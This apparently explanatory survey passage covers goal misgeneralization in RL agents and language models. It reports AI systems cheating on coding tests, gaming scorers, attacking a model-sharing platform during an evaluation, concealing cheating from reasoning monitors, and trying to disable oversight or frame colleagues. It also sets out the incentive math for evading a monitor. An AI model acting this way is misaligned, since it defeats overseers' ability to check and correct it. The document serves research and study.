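In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agent still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. Agents trained with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A proxy can therefore persist despite a fair amount of contrary evidence in training, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

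Another maze experiment tested whether an agent had learned to seek a color or a shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). The training reward fitted "find lines" and "find yellow things" equally well, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

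The preference for colour does not seem general either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents also learned to value some shapes and some colours more than others, with crosses valued most strongly and black least.

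In the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test the ratio was reversed, which made half of the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

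The keys themselves earned the agent no reward. It may have learned to pursue them because it came across them more often than it earned reward, as the theory about rare rewards would predict.

### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Letting an agent run for longer can cause a distribution shift even if nobody rearranges the environment, as happened in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments.

In one experiment, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected in a small grid and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which would destroy one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields stayed useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

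The agent had never earned a point for a shield, so its rewards were enough to distinguish the two goals. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps. The trained agent collected more shields than one trained on 200-step episodes, though it still collected apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

In another grid, the agent earned a point for each tree it cut down. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. By the formula Shah and colleagues used, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one tree left, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, and the world never reset.

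At first the agent was so unskilled that cutting trees faster always increased its reward. Its own improvement then caused a distribution shift. Once skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the lowest growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

This example is more debatable than the others. Shah and colleagues consider the agent capable of the intended task because it can cut trees at different speeds. One could also say that an agent with no experience of scarcity hasn't learned to harvest sustainably, which would make this a capability failure.

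Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have used them to detect the problem.

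The agent scored far worse than a policy that acted at random. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They note that doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1, so in this world a competent agent with the wrong goal scored lower than an incompetent one.

Shah and colleagues designed the monster and tree worlds to produce goal misgeneralization, but they describe the anti-expert case as found "in the wild". Other researchers had built that agent to study how agents learn from one another, and had already suggested training it with more varied partners to stop it from following bad ones.

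Langosco and colleagues set up all their experiments to produce goal misgeneralization, though some needed more changes than others. CoinRun puts the coin at the end by default, so they only had to change the test. The original maze game puts the cheese in a random place, so they also had to fix its position in training. Experiments like these show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it would happen if nobody were trying to cause it.

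### Is "a proxy goal" the right description?

The maze agent looks as if it has swapped one goal for another. A closer look at one of these networks suggests something messier.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, excluding mazes with the cheese in the training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. These mazes have no loops, so the agent couldn't have come across the cheese by accident on its way to the corner.

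Mini and colleagues predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the split to the cheese in steps, and from the split to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that was visually close attracted the agent more than cheese the same number of steps away on a more winding path.

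The researchers also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and high values in 11 of them marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

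Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to a place the researchers chose. This did not work everywhere, and it was less effective far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track it too.

The agent that misgeneralized therefore had internal mechanisms for pursuing the intended goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that it had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued. Saying that its goal was the corner describes this network poorly. That description may better fit an agent trained with the cheese in exactly one place, which would have had less need to learn to locate the cheese. The channels are not evidence of a mesa-objective, because a network can represent the cheese's location without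 searching through plans.

Brown and Young provide a way to describe such mixed motives. They trained 108 agents to fetch one object, or first one and then another, and watched each agent choose between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze. They gave every object A a score s(A) for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

If two objects have the same score, the agent picks each half of the time, and a larger difference makes its choice more predictable. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest, even though nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about unfamiliar pairs. These agents had something like a ranking of objects, which is more than a set of unrelated reflexes but less specific than a single goal.

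The ranking also depended on the agents' earlier training. After training on the second object, agents still placed some value on features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. An agent's latest training task may therefore not be enough to predict what it will pursue.

### Learning more than one candidate goal

The simplest remedy is to vary the right feature in training, but that requires knowing which feature it is. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried another approach with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI.

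The ACE agent first trained on normal CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, receiving no reward, and ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person looked at one picture representing each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidates with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

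The method is appealing because the person only has to answer one question. But the agent had to see the new kind of level before it could form the second candidate, so the method would not help with a shift that comes without warning. The paper tests it on only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine it.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The regret-based training from the previous section is a more general approach, which looks for levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three grid-world games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, and varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training set. The last column shows roughly what share of these levels ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

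| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in normal levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they were still competent. Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, an agent trained on 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match most regret-based methods at 200 million.

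The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also adds altered copies of stored levels. In most cases these methods picked out the distinguishing levels and needed fewer of them than ordinary training did. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

ACCEL performed best when Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the exact maximum score for each level, which they could calculate because the games are so simple. This version avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000. Nobody could calculate that maximum in a realistic task, so the researchers also tried a practical estimate, which is the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average.

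With that estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Suppose an agent that overvalues keys always opens one chest in a level where it could open three. Its best score equals its average, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. In another level with many chests, it might average two and have once opened three, which gives an estimated regret of one. The method would then choose the second level over the first, even though the first is the one that could correct the agent.

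The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of bias that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to get a high score there by luck, which would show what score was possible. The researchers think ACCEL was affected more than the simpler method because it could copy and alter levels, which let it follow the misleading estimates further.

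The methods also depend on which features of a level they can change. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but could not turn a normal level into a distinguishing one, so it had no distinguishing levels to use if the training set contained none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed it to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it could avoid goal misgeneralization even from a starting set without any distinguishing levels. However, the designers had to make the relevant feature adjustable.

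### How common is the problem?

Any real training process holds a huge number of features fixed. Shah and colleagues give as examples the absence of a pandemic or a major war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. Designers cannot vary all of these features, so it matters how many of them would expose a proxy goal if they changed.

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their examples were weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization occurs, because they had designed many of them to fail. They called for estimates of what fraction of the features held fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when varied, and for studies of how the problem changes with scale.

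Brown and Young's study is a step towards that kind of systematic work. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how a few numbers representing its values change at each stage. The model predicted behaviour well even for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. But their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes and chose between objects that differed only in colour and shape. This simple setting lets researchers ask which proxy such an agent will learn, but we still don't know what fraction of fixed features would cause trouble in a realistic environment, or how scale affects that fraction.

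## Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues also reported two cases from language models, which are AI systems that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. They put ten worked examples into the prompt (the text the model has to continue) of Gopher, a DeepMind model, and let it learn the task from those without extra training.

In each example, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asked for the unknown values one at a time and then gave the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer as soon as all the values were known. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the sum only after the user had answered.

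The ten examples fit the rule "ask about whatever is unknown", but they also fit "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, so its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, even though no reward was involved. The definition is about behaviour, so it covers a habit of asking questions even if that habit may not deserve to be called a goal.

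The other case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further on human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of practical tips. Shah and colleagues guessed that most questions in this further training had been innocent. On innocent questions, a model that always gives an informative answer earns the same ratings as one that does so unless the answer would do harm.

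But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred answers like this one. That would make it a case of reward misspecification. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed about harmful questions. Shah and colleagues left the matter open, because the answer looks the same either way.

### Training data that fit two lessons

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the training data themselves. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026) reports an experiment that rewarded language models for answering multiple-choice questions correctly, but the correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose answers by position, although the reward was accurate every time.

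This is probably the closest thing to CoinRun in a language model, with option A in place of the right-hand wall. The habit carried over to kinds of questions that the models had never trained on. Training also loosened the link between the models' written reasoning and the option they chose. Further training on questions without the flaw reversed the change, but unevenly. Like the CoinRun experiment, it says little about how often real training data have such a flaw. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization.)

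In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a way to influence what a model learns from its training answers without changing those answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions, with all the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. In a second version, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. They also ran the experiment with a mixture of Spanish and French answers, adding an instruction to only one half.

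| Training answers | Instruction during training | Answers to new questions, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and in capitals | None | Spanish and in capitals |
| Spanish and in capitals | Speak Spanish | English, often in capitals |
| Spanish and in capitals | Use capitals | Spanish, almost never in capitals |
| Half Spanish, half French | None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Speak Spanish (Spanish half only) | French |
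| Half Spanish, half French | Speak French (French half only) | Spanish |

In each case, the model mostly failed to learn the trait named in the instruction. A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives the training answers a low probability. After an instruction to speak Spanish, a model already gives Spanish words a high probability, so training on them does little to change its general behavior. It still gives capital letters a low probability, so training teaches it to use them.

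Two further results support this account by showing that the instruction's meaning mattered, not just the presence of extra text. An instruction worked only if it described the trait, and a very similar one that left the trait out had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use capitals when it was "Alice" and Spanish when it was "Bob". Instructions that relied on these invented associations worked only after the model had learned them.

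If the designers want capitals in English, training answers in Spanish are incorrect feedback. Adding an instruction to speak Spanish makes them correct. The data still fit two lessons, "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to", and removing the instruction shows which one the model learned. Here the inductive bias happened to favour the second, as the designers wanted. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning capitals, though not Qwen, so it did not perfectly separate learning the capitals from learning to speak Spanish.

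### When a narrow lesson spreads

The same technique also affects *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For instance, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to express anti-human views. Tan and colleagues got a similar effect by training on answers that expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

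Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the general bad behaviour, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A model trained this way could still misbehave in other ways if the researchers told it at test time that it wrote insecure code. That instruction had never appeared in its training and did not ask for any other misbehaviour.

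It is unclear whether these models have learned another goal. Tan and colleagues suggest the model infers malicious intent from the training data and shifts its whole character to match. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think the training mostly destabilizes the model's existing character. They asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the models often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly, and their answers varied widely. Almost all of them also dropped to about chance accuracy at distinguishing their own writing from another model's.

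The misalignment was fairly easy to undo. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes raised its score from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale that averages four measures of misalignment. A second round of fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples, such as correct medical advice or general knowledge questions, lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. If Tagade and colleagues are right, some of these models are closer to being confused than to competently pursuing the wrong goal, and "proxy goal" would describe them poorly.

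### Reward hacking in production training

Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage*, published in November 2025, studied a similar spread in a setting much closer to how companies train their models. The researchers fine-tuned a model on artificial documents about reward hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. The model learned to cheat, that is, to get the reward without properly solving the problem.

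The model's misalignment began to rise on all six of the study's tests at about the point when successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. One test checks whether a model tries to disable the systems that oversee it, and another checks whether it tries to frame a human colleague to gain more control over a company's resources. The researchers compared these results with a training run that used the same tasks but discouraged cheating.

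The scoring in the study rewarded cheating, and the model learned to cheat. Because the feedback was wrong, this is reward misspecification by the definitions in this literature, so a model that cheats on the next coding task has not misgeneralized.

The model's later behavior is harder to classify. Nobody rewarded it for framing a colleague. It apparently learned something broader from the cheating than "cheat on coding tasks", which is a kind of misgeneralization in the everyday sense. But it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires correct feedback.

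When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The scoring was just as flawed as before, so the spread of bad behaviour also depended on the context in which the model earned its reward. Tagade and colleagues note that developers already use inoculation in frontier systems.

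### Why the training signal matters

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

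These agents may have learned "get a passing score" as a proxy for "do the task", but outsiders can't tell because they don't know what the agents' training rewarded. The two goals go together as long as tasks are solvable and scorers are reliable. When a task is impossible, an agent can get a passing score only without doing the task.

Agents that try to work out how a scorer works may have learned to do so in either of two ways. If scorers in training sometimes passed agents that had cheated, the feedback was wrong, and the agents were doing what it had trained them to do. But even if training only ever rewarded honest solutions, the agents could have learned to satisfy the scorer, since that would have earned them exactly the same reward. Friedl and colleagues proved that correct feedback alone cannot rule this out. Only this second case is goal misgeneralization.

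METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. It had earlier called for broader investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would include checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

Some agents seem to have cared about more than their own scores. They risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that unless it thought its score was already lost, as some of them did. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents. Much of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which is useful but not fully reliable (Anthropic,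 *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues for an explanation closer to wrong feedback. Imagine a training process that rewards an agent for completing a mission and penalizes it when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains the agent g points, and an imperfect monitor catches it with probability q and takes away p points, then breaking the rule pays whenever

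g > q × p.

If breaking a rule earns the agent 1 point and carries a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and losing 5 points, the agent gains half a point on average by breaking it. Training would then favour treating the rule as an obstacle. More training could also make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

The inequality is true, but an analysis of incentives can't show whether it describes OpenAI's training. There is also some evidence that further development need not make models cheat more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That could be because the companies fixed their rewards, improved their monitors or did something else.

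Google has disclosed a case that is much easier to classify. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported in October that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's safety report. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the model began to mention cheating much less, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased. The share of cheats that it didn't mention more than tripled. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same.

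Google wanted less cheating, but its penalty also applied to talking about cheating. A model could avoid that part of the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. The feedback was therefore wrong, and we need not assume that the model misread it. We can say this about Google's model but not about OpenAI's agents only because Google disclosed what it penalized.

Better measurements might eventually make this evidence less dependent on accidents and disclosures. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to a commercial model would still require access to that model's training.

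### What will more advanced systems learn?

People who expect much more capable AI disagree about whether it will have proxy goals. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), published in April 2025 as part of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, sets out the main possibilities for an imagined system called Agent-3. Agent-3 can do the work of a human research engineer and was trained mostly by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

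Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each guessed the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can feature at once, so the columns add up to far more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
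| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or instrumentally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

To illustrate a proxy goal, Kokotajlo supposes that Agent-3's early training included thousands of computer games. Many games display a score, and raising it is usually a good way to earn reward, so Agent-3 might come to value rising scores for their own sake. If someone later added a score counter to the chat program Agent-3 used at work, trying to raise the number would somewhat distract it from its job.

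The same row of the table also covers *instrumentally useful* goals, such as gaining knowledge or resources, which help with almost any task. Agent-3 might come to pursue these for their own sake as well. The grouping is slightly awkward because a goal tied to score counters would probably cause odd behaviour that developers could notice and correct, whereas a goal of acquiring resources could keep helping the system do well at its work. Since the row combines both kinds of goal, the 50%, 80% and 50% are not estimates of how likely an ordinary proxy is.

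Kokotajlo raises an objection to the proxy hypothesis. The intended goal and the goals in the written specification would also earn high reward in training, so it is unclear why the system would learn a proxy instead. As with the objection to the counting argument, the answer depends on inductive bias, and Kokotajlo admits that predicting which goals are easiest to learn is "more an art than a science (if even that)".

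His main experimental example is the maze agent that learned to go to the top-right corner. He says it ignores cheese elsewhere. That overstates the behavior of the agent that Mini and colleagues examined, which still reached the cheese in most of their test mazes. Their results better fit the row for different goals in different situations, to which all three forecasters gave at least 80%.

Apart from the two rows for mixtures of goals, the three forecasters disagree most about reward as a goal. The argument for expecting a reward-seeking system is that any other goal will sometimes lead the system to get less reward in training, and each time this happens, training will push it closer to caring about reward directly. Kokotajlo replies that such conflicts may be too rare to matter, or may never arise in training. The argument therefore works only if training contains enough of what Abdel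 Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing situations.

Seeking reward can also be hard to distinguish from pursuing a proxy. Shah and colleagues imagined an AI that writes changes to software and learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Later, a much more capable version steals money and bribes people to click, though they call the details of this story quite implausible. They describe the AI's goal as misgeneralized, but a click of approval is also very close to what the training rewarded.

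Researchers can at least test for reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader rewards and what others, such as its users, want. They applied it to copies of a model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and checked whether later copies were more likely to do what the grader rewards.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, though a negative result from one open model doesn't show what the training of larger commercial systems produces.
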